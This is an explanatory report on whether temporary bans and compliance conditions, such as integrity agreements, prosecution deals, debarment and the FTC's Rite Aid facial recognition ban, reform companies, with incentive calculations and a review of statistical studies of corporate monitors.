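# Do temporary bans with compliance conditions reform companies that misuse AI?

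## How bans with conditions for return work

A ban with conditions for return stops a company from doing something for a time and lets it start again only after it has put controls in place to prevent a repeat or satisfied a supervisor. In 2024, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years, and allowed it to resume after that only if it first had a programme for managing the risks. Governments have used such remedies for decades against hospitals, banks, contractors and accounting firms, mostly over fraud and bribery. They have only recently begun using them against AI companies, so most of the evidence on whether the remedies change a company comes from older industries.

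The remedy takes several legal forms. Under a corporate integrity agreement (CIA), a US health care company accepts years of compliance duties to avoid exclusion from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. Under a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors hold back criminal charges while the company meets set terms, sometimes overseen by a corporate monitor, an outsider whom the government approves and the company pays. Debarment excludes a company from public contracts or from projects funded by a development bank. A regulator can also cap or suspend a single activity while the rest of the business continues.

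A company under an integrity agreement or a deal with prosecutors usually keeps trading throughout, but it must meet the conditions to avoid a ban. A debarred or capped company has already lost something and must meet the conditions to get it back.

| Form | What triggers it | What the company loses | Who supervises | Who pays the supervisor | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate integrity agreement | Settlement of a health care fraud claim | Nothing at first; access to federal health programmes after a serious breach | Inspector general's staff and an outside reviewer | The company pays the reviewer | Five years, then review of a final report |
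| Deferred or non-prosecution agreement | A criminal investigation that could lead to charges | Money, sometimes a line of business; its shield from charges after a breach | Prosecutors, and in a few cases a monitor | The company pays the monitor | End of the term, now rarely more than three years |
| US debarment | Conviction, civil judgment or an official's finding | New federal contracts | The agency's debarring official | Usually no outside supervisor | A date, generally within three years |
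| World Bank debarment | A finding of misconduct such as fraud or corruption | Contracts on projects the Bank finances | The Bank's compliance officer, sometimes an outside expert | The company pays the expert | The officer's finding that the company met the conditions |
| Cap or suspension of one activity | A regulator's finding or a settlement | That activity | The regulator | The company pays any outside assessor | A date, or the regulator's decision |

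### Integrity agreements in health care

The process starts when the US government accuses a health care company of cheating Medicare or another federal programme, often under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money lost to fraud. If the two sides settle, the company typically admits nothing. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) can seek to exclude the company from federal health programmes, which may cost a hospital or laboratory much of its income. Under an integrity agreement, the office promises not to seek exclusion, according to its *Corporate Integrity Agreements*. The office does not ask for an agreement in every fraud case, and a company can refuse one. It recorded a refusal by Negril Incorporated on 21 September 2026, and an agreement with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics took effect about six weeks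 later.

A company that signs a corporate integrity agreement with HHS's Office of Inspector General (OIG) must hire a compliance officer, restrict its hiring of people the government has excluded, and send the office an implementation report followed by annual reports. In most cases it must also hire an independent review organisation, such as an accounting firm or a consultancy, to check its bills. The company chooses the reviewer. According to OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*, the office keeps no approved list, but most agreements give it 30 days to reject the company's choice, and it can ask for a replacement later if it doubts the reviewer's independence.

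In most agreements, the reviewer draws 100 paid claims at random and checks whether the company coded and billed each one correctly. In newer agreements, the reviewer also checks whether the patient needed the treatment. If the company cannot find the paperwork for a claim, it counts as an error and the reviewer may not replace it with another. The company must repay any overpayment in the sample within 60 days and report more serious matters, such as a probable breach of the law, to the office within 30 days. Government lawyers and analysts also visit some companies, usually for a day and a half or two days, and often interview employees one to one.

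A company that misses a duty pays a fixed sum for each day of delay. A material breach, such as failing to hire the reviewer or breaking the terms repeatedly, can lead to the exclusion that the company signed the agreement to avoid. A company cannot earn early release through good conduct, because the office expects full compliance from everyone. The office may let a company with capable staff use its own auditors in place of the outside reviewer. If the company sells the business, the buyer normally takes on the duties unless the office agrees otherwise in writing.

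### Deals with prosecutors

US law can make a company criminally liable for what one employee did on the job, if the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. This gives prosecutors great power over companies, but for a long time they seldom used it, because a conviction could ruin a firm and hurt innocent employees and shareholders. *Structural Reform Prosecution* (Garrett, 2007) showed that this changed after the accounting scandals that began with the energy company Enron. Prosecutors pursued large organisations far more often and traded the charges for internal reforms, and within a few years thirty-five leading corporations had signed such deals. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to close its entire private tax practice and to accept a monitor for three years, a former chair of the US markets regulator.

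The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* place deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements in a "middle ground" between dropping a case and convicting the company. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file the charge and later drop it, whereas under a non-prosecution agreement they never file it. Prosecutors weigh eleven factors when deciding how to proceed, including how far the wrongdoing spread, the company's record, and the harm that charges would do to innocent people. They also consider the company's compliance programme both at the time of the offence and at the time of their decision, which gives a company under investigation a reason to start reforming before anyone orders it to. If the company breaks the terms of an agreement, prosecutors can go ahead with the case. Garrett found that prosecutors alone decide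 whether a breach has occurred, and that the agreements typically give judges no say.

Prosecutors also decide whether to require a monitor. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, set the rules for the Justice Department's Criminal Division, which he then headed. Prosecutors must consider how likely serious misconduct is to recur, whether a regulator already watches the company, how good the compliance programme has become, and whether the company has tested it. They may never impose a monitor as a punishment. The company nominates three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. No candidate may have worked for the company in the previous two years, and the company must promise not to hire the monitor for two years after the job ends. Galeotti also required a cap on hourly rates and a budget that prosecutors approve phase by phase.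 Whether or not there is a monitor, company leaders must certify at the end, under penalty of law, that they have put an effective compliance programme in place.

Monitors have become uncommon. The Justice Department's Fraud Section was overseeing 39 companies, of which 33 reported on themselves and six had monitors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section’s 2025 Year in Review*. Under a department-wide policy of March 2026, a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and repairs the damage can usually avoid charges. A company that narrowly fails to qualify, for instance because the department already knew of the misconduct, can get a non-prosecution agreement of under three years with no monitor, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The networking company Extreme Networks got the first such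 agreement in October 2026 over sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer and agreed to pay about $976,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026).

Supervision has also grown shorter. Prosecutors now limit terms to three years except in very rare cases and have been reviewing older agreements for early release, according to the law firm Robins Kaplan. Compliance Week found in *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025) that some monitorships ended early after Galeotti's memorandum while others stayed in place. Findings about monitors from earlier years therefore describe heavier supervision than most companies would face today.

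The same system applies to AI companies. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the US government now officially calls "Super Intelligence". Robinson (2026) reported in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* that prosecutors are to ask whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Instructing an AI system to "follow the law" is not enough on its own. Smalley (2026) noted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance adds no new legal duties and that unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable.

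### Debarment from contracts

A debarred company cannot win new government contracts, though it may keep its private customers. US officials can debar a contractor after a conviction, a civil judgment or their own finding that it committed a listed offence, and can suspend it earlier, on suspicion or indictment. They do not have to do either, even when the grounds are clear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*. The decision depends on whether the government can safely buy from the company now, which the rules call "present responsibility". Once a ground for debarment exists, the contractor has to prove its present responsibility. The *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists points for the official to weigh, including whether managers understand how serious the misconduct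 was, have set up programmes to prevent a repeat, and have had enough time to remove the cause. The government and the company can also resolve the case through a contract called an administrative agreement.

The length of a debarment depends on the seriousness of its cause and should generally not exceed three years, according to the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Period of debarment*. Officials take any earlier suspension into account and can extend the period. They can also shorten it, for instance after a genuine change of owners or managers.

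Until 2010, the standard penalty at the World Bank, which lends to developing countries, was debarment for a set time. Since then it has been debarment with conditional release, and the main condition is usually a compliance programme that satisfies the Bank. The Bank made the change to rehabilitate companies and to lower the risk to its own money and reputation. A company must apply for release and show documents proving that its programme operates, not just written policies. A compliance officer on the Bank's staff makes the decision, and a company that is refused can appeal to the Bank's Sanctions Board. The officer may require an outside expert, in which case the company proposes at least three candidates, chooses among those the officer accepts, and pays. The officer can also pair the company with a "mentor", a firm that has already earned its own release.

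### Suspension of one activity

*In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, an FTC order, bans the company from using facial recognition for five years, but the company can go on selling medicines. According to the FTC, the technology had led employees to accuse innocent shoppers of theft. A federal judge entered the settlement on 26 February 2024, and the FTC issued its order on 5 March. A separate provision of the order forbids Rite Aid to run a facial recognition system unless it first sets up a monitoring programme, with a written risk assessment before each system goes live and at least once a year afterwards. The chief executive must certify compliance to the FTC every year, and the company must obtain outside assessments of its information security.

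Other regulators leave the end date open. In 2018, the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's size until the bank improved its governance and controls.

### Fixed-term bans and conditional release

A fixed-term ban ends on a set date whether or not the company has changed. Conditional release ends a ban only after a minimum period has passed and a named official finds that the company has met the conditions. The two give a company quite different reasons to spend money on reform, even though they can look alike when announced.

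Suppose a two-year ban costs a company $2 million a month in lost profit, and a serious compliance programme would cost $10 million. Under a fixed-term ban, the company loses $48 million whatever it does, so the programme is worth its cost only if it saves money later, perhaps through fewer fines. Under conditional release with the same two-year minimum, a company without a programme keeps losing $2 million a month after the second year. By the end of the sixth extra month, those additional losses exceed the cost of the programme.

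If the banned activity earns only $50,000 a month, the same programme would take 200 months to earn back its cost, so the company would do better to stay out. A company can also win release by meeting the official's standard for reform, which may fall short of actual reform. The World Bank's requirement for proof that a programme operates therefore matters as much as the condition itself.

Most remedies fall between these models. The Rite Aid ban ends on a set date, but the duty to have a programme in place continues. US debarment has an end date that an official can change. An integrity agreement gives a company strong reasons to avoid a breach but little reason to do better than the terms require, because doing so would not shorten the five-year period.

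### Three questions about reform

When people say that a penalty reformed a company, they may mean that the company broke fewer rules under supervision, or that the improvement lasted after supervision ended. They may also mean that the penalty caused the improvement, which could instead have come from new managers or a change in the market. A study can test one of these claims without testing the others.

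A full ban complicates the question about supervision, because a chain of shops without facial recognition cannot misidentify anybody with it. Five years without a misidentification under the ban are therefore no evidence that the company has changed, and useful evidence begins only when the chain starts using the technology again.

Cause is the hardest of the three to establish, because officials do not choose companies at random. Under Galeotti's rules, officials assign monitors to companies with a high risk of a serious repeat violation and a weak or untested compliance programme. Monitored companies may therefore break more rules later than unmonitored ones even if the monitors helped. The bias can also make a ban look more effective than it was. A company released from a World Bank ban has built a programme that satisfied an official, but it might have reformed without the ban. These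 are selection effects, differences that come from which companies were in each group rather than from what officials did to them.

The usual way to reduce the problem is a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure the change in the supervised group, measure the change over the same period in similar companies without supervision, and subtract. Suppose monitored firms fall from 10 violations a year to 7, while comparable firms without monitors fall from 10 to 9. The monitored firms improved by 3, but 1 of those would probably have come anyway:

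(7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −3 − (−1) = −2

The estimated effect is therefore 2 fewer violations a year. A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the monitors with 3.

The estimate depends on the assumption that, without monitors, violations in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the monitored firms normally commit 8 violations a year and that prosecutors caught them in an unusually bad year of 10. Even without a monitor, they would have returned to 8, and the general fall of 1 would have taken them to 7. The method would still give an effect of 2, although the true effect is zero. Researchers guard against this by checking whether violations in the two groups moved together for several years before the monitors arrived, because a single earlier year is not enough.

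The number of recorded violations also depends on how closely regulators look. Suppose a company commits 20 violations a year and regulators find half of them, so 10 are recorded. Under a monitor, the company commits only 14, but closer inspection finds three in four. The recorded number is then 10.5, and the monitor seems to have achieved nothing. After the monitor leaves, the company goes back to committing 20 violations, but regulators find only 35 per cent of them, so the recorded number drops to 7 and the company appears to have reformed.

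Integrity agreements can themselves raise the number of recorded violations, because they require a company to have its claims sampled and to report its own lapses. A rising count can be a good sign. Under the December 2026 guidance, prosecutors may treat early detection that leads to repair and self-reporting as strong evidence that a programme works, Smalley reported. With AI, there may be few records to count. Some companies use AI models under "zero data retention", which means the provider stores neither prompts nor outputs, with some exceptions. Prosecutors are now to ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence of what its systems did, according to Robinson.

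## Why a conditional ban might change a company, and why it might not

Records of violations are hard to interpret, so it helps to work out beforehand what effects a ban with conditions for return should have. While the ban lasts, it stops the harm and costs the company profit. The company may learn skills it lacked by meeting the conditions, and the review before the ban is lifted may keep out companies that don't intend to change. Afterward, fear of a second ban may keep managers careful. But a company that would rather not change has other options, and several cost less than reform.

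### The ban itself

In criminology, incapacitation means preventing an offence by making it impossible. It works whatever a company's managers think or want, so it can stop people whom fines do not deter. In *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) drew on Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, during which regulators told him of owners who so resented government instructions that they let the government close their homes rather than obey. Ayres and Braithwaite thought such owners were probably rare but capable of the worst damage, and concluded that the law needs penalties that disable as well as deter. But incapacitation ends with the ban and does not change the company's habits.

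Deterrence works on companies that count costs. Arlen and Kahan, in a draft of *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution*, gave the basic condition. If C is the cost of good compliance and P is the chance that the authorities punish a company without it, the penalty F must satisfy

F ≥ C / P

If the authorities punish one neglectful company in four, the threatened penalty must therefore be at least 240 to make a programme that costs 60 worth paying for. Some companies do not own enough to pay that. Arlen and Kahan note that firms in industries such as hazardous waste tend to keep little capital in order to limit what they can lose. A ban has the same limit, since it cannot cost a company more than the business is worth.

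The cost of a ban also depends on how much the company earns from the banned activity, which may have little to do with the harm the activity did. Auriol and Søreide (2017), in *An economic analysis of debarment*, concluded that excluding companies from public contracts makes little difference when competition is strong, presumably because each contract then brings in little profit. When competition is weak, exclusion may deter corruption if companies value future contracts and run some risk of being caught.

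### What the conditions add

Lost profit gives a company a reason to improve but doesn't show it how. Ford and Hess (2011), in *Corporate Monitorships and New Governance Regulation*, argued that monitors can help with this. Their ideal monitor would look for the causes of the misconduct with employees at every level, rather than check a standard list of controls, and would stay long enough to do it properly. One person they interviewed said companies seldom manage this alone because everyday business crowds out the agreed reforms once the crisis has passed, and it takes an outsider with a timetable to get them finished.

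The monitors Ford and Hess studied often fell short of this ideal. In 2008 they interviewed 20 people, nine of whom had served as monitors for US authorities. The monitor was often a former prosecutor or other official with no training in running a compliance programme. One looked only at technical controls because he believed that culture couldn't be measured, although the government's press releases had blamed that company's offences on its culture. No company agreed to talk to Ford and Hess, and they had no data on whether misconduct recurred, so their study is better evidence of how monitors worked than of what the monitors achieved.

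In their 2017 article, Arlen and Kahan doubt that prosecutors should impose compliance duties on most companies. They argue that it is better to announce duties to all companies in advance, and to punish companies more heavily if they neglect those duties and then break the law. Orders written after a crime reach only the companies that the authorities catch. The prosecutors who write them may not know the industry, and a company can face criminal charges for breaching an order even if nobody commits another crime. Some companies neglect compliance because penalties are too low, which higher penalties would fix, while others misjudge in good faith what the law requires and need only clearer guidance.

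They allow one exception, for companies with what they call "policing agency costs", where senior managers gain personally from weak compliance although the company would be better off with strong compliance. Their example is the head of a health care company whose pay depends on the year's profit. Loose controls let managers abroad sign consulting deals with doctors who are likely to steer sales to the company. If the authorities later decide that the payments were bribes, the company pays the fine, while the chief executive can probably keep the bonus. A bigger fine does little to change the chief executive's decision, because the company pays it. Regulators cannot easily identify such companies in advance, but prosecutors who have just investigated a crime often can.

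An order to such a company should therefore give precise duties to particular people who can expect to be held accountable for neglecting them, or move control of compliance to people who gain less from lax compliance, such as outside directors or a monitor. Arlen and Kahan would generally not impose duties where a controlling shareholder can control the managers, or where the company has since changed hands. They would also not impose them where managers reported the offence before anyone threatened to expose it and then cooperated fully. Prosecutors have been far less selective. Of the 185 agreements that Arlen and Kahan counted from 2008 to 2014, 152 required a compliance programme and 58 required a monitor.

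Their argument weakens the case for relying on lost profit alone, because a ban that hurts only the company leaves that chief executive with the same incentives as before. It is a weaker objection to conditions set by a regulator that supervises one industry every day and knows it well. A different objection applies to any official who writes conditions case by case. Arlen (2016), in *Prosecuting Beyond the Rule of Law*, argued that prosecutors' wide freedom to create new legal duties for individual companies conflicts with the rule of law.

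### Compliance for show

A review before release can separate companies that have changed from those that have not, but only if unreformed companies find it hard to pass. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that passing is easy. Companies can copy the outward signs of an effective programme, such as codes and training sessions, and courts and regulators struggle to tell whether it works. A company that profits from breaking the law can get lighter treatment without breaking the law any less. Honest companies also waste money on unnecessary procedures to protect themselves when an employee eventually breaks a rule.

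One of her examples is a harassment case from 2000. A US appeals court held that the supermarket chain Publix did not count as knowing about the harassment, although the employee had complained to three of its managers. The complaints were informal, and Publix had a well-publicised policy that named other channels for complaints.

Krawiec was writing mainly about courts and agencies that review a compliance programme after an offence to decide how much to blame the company. An official who decides when to lift a ban has more leverage, because the official can ask for records, interview staff and keep the ban in place until satisfied. But Arlen and Kahan point out that a programme's success depends mostly on the attention, commitment and courage of the compliance staff, and that outsiders can best judge these qualities by seeing how the programme handled an actual violation. Under a full ban,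 the official has to decide without that evidence.

### When faking is cheaper

A small calculation shows how good the review has to be. Take a company whose ban costs it 100 a year. A real compliance programme costs 60 and passes the review. A programme for show costs 10, and the reviewer sees through it with probability q. If that happens, the company stays out for two more years, which costs 200, and must then build the real programme for 60. The company has already lost the profit from the original ban whichever it chooses, so that loss drops out of the comparison. Faking is cheaper when

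10 + q × (200 + 60) < 60

that is, when q is below 50/260, or about 0.19.

| Chance that the reviewer sees through a fake | Cost of a real programme | Expected cost of a fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 88 |

A reviewer therefore needs to expose just one fake in five. That rate is enough only because two more years out of the market are expensive. If the activity earned 20 a year instead of 100, being caught faking would cost the company an extra 100 in total, and the reviewer would have to expose half of all fakes.

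A fixed-term ban has no review, so q is zero and a fake programme always leaves the company better off than a real one. If nobody asks to see a programme, the company can skip the fake too and save the 10 it would have cost.

Companies also differ in how far they are from compliance. Suppose a second company faces the same ban but would need to spend 200 on a real programme because it has more to fix. Faking is then the better choice until q reaches about 0.48. If the reviewer exposes three fakes in ten, the first company would reform and the second would fake it, so the companies most in need of reform are the most likely to try to deceive the reviewer.

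The chance that misconduct is exposed depends on who monitors the company. Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company that prosecutors accused of conspiring to commit securities fraud, had to pay for its own monitor. Arlen and Kahan see little risk in such arrangements, since prosecutors can easily check that a company has hired its monitor and that the monitor reports to them. Prosecutors have a much harder time checking how thorough the monitor is, and a monitor who hopes for work from other companies has a reason not to be too thorough. Some monitors told Ford and Hess that the government hardly responded to their reports. A field experiment on how auditors in India were paid also supports the worry that monitors won't look thoroughly.

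### After release

So far the example has counted the real programme as a single expense, but compliance staff and audits cost money every year. Suppose upkeep costs 20 a year. Once the ban ends, the company can save that money by letting the programme decay. If the regulator notices and bans it again, the company loses 260, made up of 200 over two more years and 60 to rebuild the programme. Keeping the programme is worth it only if dropping it raises the yearly chance of a new ban by at least 20/260, or one in thirteen.

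That chance can come from continued inspections, or from new violations that a working programme would have prevented and that somebody would detect. Once inspections stop, it can come only from the violations. If those are rare or hard to detect, the company does best to abandon the programme. The theory therefore predicts relapse unless checks continue, and researchers have measured a relapse of this kind after monitors left.

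Not every company calculates like this. Ayres and Braithwaite report that for-profit nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted. When asked why, managers said it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what residents needed. Braithwaite also saw many managers talk about responsibility without acting on it. The model therefore probably overstates relapse among companies whose managers came to believe in the compliance programme, and is more accurate for those that built one only to get the ban lifted.

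### Leaving instead of reforming

A company that earned little from the banned activity may choose not to return to it. The ban then protects the public from that company without reforming it.

A conditional ban is less likely to reform a company if its owners can close it and open another under a new name. Suppose this costs 30, half the price of a real compliance programme, and the new company escapes the ban. The company would then fake a programme if the reviewer's chance of detecting the fake were below about 0.08, and reopen under a new name if it were higher. Better review would push companies from faking to reopening, but no review would get them to reform. Stricter conditions make little difference unless the ban follows the owners and managers into the new business.

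A company can also move its misconduct without closing anything. If it is barred from one activity, it might shift the same staff and methods into a related one, or buy the forbidden service from a contractor.

### Whether the regulator can carry out its threat

All these calculations assume that a failed review always extends the ban by two years. If the company expects the regulator to impose the extension only half the time, the expected cost of a fake falls to 10 + 130q, and the reviewer must expose 38 per cent of fakes instead of 19.

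Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of penalties to deal with this problem. A regulator begins with persuasion and escalates only if the company keeps refusing to comply, first to a warning letter, then to a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the permanent loss of its licence. Once the company complies, the regulator forgives it. They expected most cases to end near the bottom of the pyramid because companies know how far up the regulator can go.

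Intermediate penalties are needed because a regulator whose only penalty is drastic can seldom use it. If it can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, it will let most offences pass, and the stations will know this. Penalties that grow with each delay also remove the incentive to stall. Without them, a company can gain by delaying and bargaining over the rules, even when complying would cost it less than the eventual penalty.

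A ban after serious harm starts near the top of the enforcement pyramid, so smaller penalties have to come afterwards. A regulator is unlikely to ban a company for two more years over a late report. Health care integrity agreements use a smaller penalty, a daily charge for delay.

Conditional release also resembles what economists call a "super-punishment", a short painful phase followed by a longer phase of return. Ayres and Braithwaite explain that a company has a reason to cooperate with such a punishment because cooperating ends the painful phase sooner. The company's cooperation also makes the punishment cheaper for the government to carry out.

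Being too tough can make companies less cooperative. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that managers who think of themselves as responsible resent being treated as cheats, and that companies across an industry learn to share legal tactics for resisting punishment if that is all they expect. Ford and Hess found that a company is also less likely to cooperate with a monitor it thinks it does not need.

The evidence for the pyramid is thin. Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers, including the power to take over banks or stop production on oil rigs, but almost never used them. The data could not show whether these regulators got better results than others. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite asked how far a regulator can build a reputation for invincibility by bluffing, and called for fieldwork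 to find out.

Prosecutors have sometimes followed through on their threats to punish companies that break such agreements. In 2008 the Justice Department revoked its agreement with Aibel Group after deciding that the company had not met the terms. Aibel pleaded guilty to the original bribery offence and received a $4.2 million fine and two years' probation. In 2015, after discovering further misconduct at the bank UBS, the department moved to convict it over rigging interest rates, despite a 2012 agreement with the bank.

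## Statistical comparisons of companies with and without a monitor

If the theory is right, a company will break fewer rules while an outsider is checking on it and slip back once the checks stop. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) was the first large statistical test of this on US corporate monitors. Companies with a monitor committed 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations than comparable companies without one, but only while the monitor was there. The evidence that violations fell is fairly good, but the evidence that they rose again afterwards is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

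### What the study measured

Gallo and her colleagues collected 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department signed with listed companies from 2001 to 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor, for an average of 31 months, and the other 134 served as the comparison group. Most companies in the comparison group still had to pay a penalty and build or improve a compliance programme, so the study measures the effect of adding a monitor to an agreement, not the effect of the agreement itself.

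The violations come from Violation Tracker, a database in which the non-profit group Good Jobs First collects penalties from 47 federal agencies. The companies had 8,820 violations from 2000 to 2019, few of them closely related to the crimes that led to the monitorships. Foreign bribery cases accounted for 27 of the 59 monitorships but only about 2 per cent of the violations, while 37 per cent concerned employment rules and 25 per cent the environment. The results therefore reflect how law-abiding a company was in general, and provide little evidence about whether it went back to paying bribes.

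The method was difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the model was

log(1 + violations) = company + year + β × (monitored, during agreement) + γ × (monitored, after agreement)

where the first two terms absorb lasting differences between companies and changes that affected all of them in a given year. In the basic version β was −0.267, which translates into a change of

e^(−0.267) − 1 ≈ −0.23

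or 23 per cent fewer violations. The estimate for the years afterwards, γ, was −0.091, or about 9 per cent fewer. That second figure has a wide margin of error. A standard 95 per cent interval runs from 26 per cent fewer violations to 12 per cent more, so the data are compatible with a complete relapse and also with an improvement that lasted. The yearly averages do favour relapse, because the two groups' lines moved apart during the agreements and appeared to converge after they ended.

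Gallo and colleagues put the benefit at 8 to 12 fewer violations per company. They calculated this as 18 to 25 per cent of the average company's 46 violations, but those violations built up over twenty years, and a monitor stayed for less than three. An average company would have had about six violations in 31 months, so the same percentages give a reduction of between one and one and a half violations.

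### Whether the two groups were comparable

A company that reported its own wrongdoing was about 20 percentage points less likely to get a monitor, while companies with larger penalties or fewer independent directors were more likely to get one. Size, debt and profitability made no clear difference. To address this selection effect, the study used three methods to make the groups more alike and repeated the comparison with each.

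Coarsened exact matching sorts companies into broad classes, for instance by size and by whether they reported themselves, and compares only companies in the same class. Entropy balancing keeps nearly all of them but gives more weight to the unmonitored companies that most resemble the monitored ones. The third method removes everything about the monitor from the agreements, then matches companies whose compliance duties are worded similarly.

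| Comparison | While the monitor was there | After the monitor left |
|---|---|---|
| All 193 agreements | 18–25% fewer violations | 3–10% fewer |
| Coarsened exact matching | 23–25% fewer | 10–14% fewer |
| Entropy balancing | 25–32% fewer | From 9% fewer to 2% more |
| Matching on the agreement's wording | 18–19% fewer | 1–2% fewer |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The fall during the monitorship is statistically significant with every method, but only at the 10 per cent level with the matching on wording. At that level, chance would produce a result this large up to one time in ten if there were no real effect.

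Some other terms of the agreements did seem to have lasting effects. After their agreements ended, companies that had been ordered to change their accounting had about 26 per cent fewer violations than companies without that term, and those ordered to change their board had about 15 per cent fewer. These differences appeared with or without a monitor and were no larger with one. Prosecutors also chose which companies got these terms, so the same doubts about selection apply. Still, this is a hint that changing a company's structure may have a longer-lasting effect than monitoring it.

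Matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. For example, prosecutors may have seen something in a company's managers that appears in no database. By the study's calculation, such hidden factors would have to influence the result at least twice as strongly as the recorded ones to explain away the fall. This is reassuring, but it rests on assumptions about how the hidden and recorded factors relate.

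### Whether the counts could mislead

Regulators may leave a company alone while a monitor is watching it, in which case the number of penalties would fall without any change in behaviour. Gallo and colleagues checked this with inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and reported no significant drop at monitored companies. But among companies that the agency inspected at all, they estimated about 23 per cent fewer inspections during the monitorship, a drop almost as large as the fall in violations. The estimate narrowly missed statistical significance and may be noise, but the check doesn't rule out reduced scrutiny as an explanation for the fall in violations.

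Timing is also a problem, because Violation Tracker does not give the year in which a company broke the rule. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, used the same database and estimated from prosecutions and accounting cases that punishment usually comes two to four years after misconduct ends. She therefore moved each violation back by two years. Gallo and her colleagues describe no such adjustment. Some penalties imposed while a monitor was on site must have been for earlier conduct, and some imposed after the monitor left may have been for conduct during the monitorship. The lag is probably shorter for a workplace safety fine than for a fraud, and safety and employment cases make up much of the data. Even so, the lag makes the fall during monitorships and the rise afterward harder to interpret.

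A monitor's closer inspection probably biases the count the other way, so the true improvement during the monitorship could be larger than the recorded one.

### Changes in norms

Under the Justice Department's rules, a monitor's main job is to judge whether a company has an effective ethics and compliance programme. Gallo and colleagues tested whether monitors changed companies' ethics and compliance by studying earnings calls, the telephone conferences in which managers discuss results with investors. They used only the part where managers answer questions, because it is less rehearsed. They started with words such as "ethics" and "compliance", added others using software that learns which words appear in similar contexts, and measured how much of this vocabulary managers used.

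Managers at monitored companies used 24 to 28 per cent more of this language while the monitor was in place. The paper says that their use of it then fell back, but its estimates do not show a fall. On the paper's scale, the increase was 0.261 or 0.314 during the monitorship, depending on which calls were included, and 0.273 or 0.339 afterwards. The later estimates are slightly higher, but they are less precise and so not statistically significant at the usual level.

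The paper also argues that monitors reduced violations by changing norms. The evidence for this is thin. The effect is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and its sign is positive, which at face value means that more talk of ethics went with more violations. Talk of ethics is also a weak measure of norms, because managers have good reason to mention compliance when a monitor is present.

Monitors who had done the job before, or who stayed longer, seem to have improved companies' ethics language more, and the improvement lasted after they left. They had no detectable effect on violations, although with only 59 monitored companies the test could easily have missed one. The pattern fits Ford and Hess's doubts about monitors with no compliance training. Of the 57 monitors whom Gallo and her colleagues could identify, 72 per cent were former prosecutors and only a quarter had been monitors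 before.

### What monitors cost

Companies rarely publish what they pay for a monitor. Using press reports and talks with lawyers, the study estimated that a whole monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million on average, or about 2 per cent of the average company's net income. One reportedly cost $130 million. The monitor's own fees account for $8 million to $10.7 million of the average cost, assuming full-time work at $1,500 to $2,000 an hour. The rest goes to the monitor's team of lawyers, accountants and consultants.

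If a monitor prevents one or one and a half recorded violations, each prevented violation costs between $20 million and $50 million. This crude estimate leaves out violations that regulators never caught, and preventing one large bribery scheme might justify the whole cost. But it suggests that monitors are hard to justify if they prevent only the ordinary violations that the study counted.

Monitored companies also became less inventive. After the monitor left, they applied for about 43 per cent fewer patents than the comparison companies. (The article's text says "43 fewer patents", but the estimate is based on a logarithm, so it is a percentage.) The stock market value of their patents was 56 per cent lower, and they had spent less on research while the monitor was there. The article suggests that managers under supervision avoid risky projects, and that this loss of innovation may be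 why they drop the reforms later. All three results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and a company might cut its research after a serious scandal for reasons unrelated to the monitor.

### Agreements compared with convictions

Shirley asked more broadly whether companies behave better after a deferred or non-prosecution agreement than after a guilty plea. A plea brings a conviction but usually little supervision afterwards. She collected 127 agreements and 85 pleas by US listed companies and followed their conduct from 2003 to 2018.

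The results are mixed. After an agreement, a company was 14 percentage points less likely in a given year to commit a crime that the Justice Department later prosecuted. Guilty pleas made no difference. Companies with agreements were also 8 points less likely to face accounting charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, but 7 points more likely to be penalised by some other regulator. One reading is that the reforms prevent offences that could bring a company back before prosecutors but do little about others.

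That reading needs some caution, because agreements' advantage in reducing repeat crime disappears when Shirley looks only at financial crimes. For those crimes, the estimated fall is 18 points after an agreement and 21 after a plea, though the second figure is based on only 18 pleas and is very uncertain. The two groups of companies also differ a great deal. Prosecutors settled 38 of 43 foreign bribery cases with agreements and 30 of 34 environmental cases with pleas, and the companies with agreements had nearly three times the assets. Shirley says her results are associations, since nobody publishes the reasons for choosing one settlement over the other.

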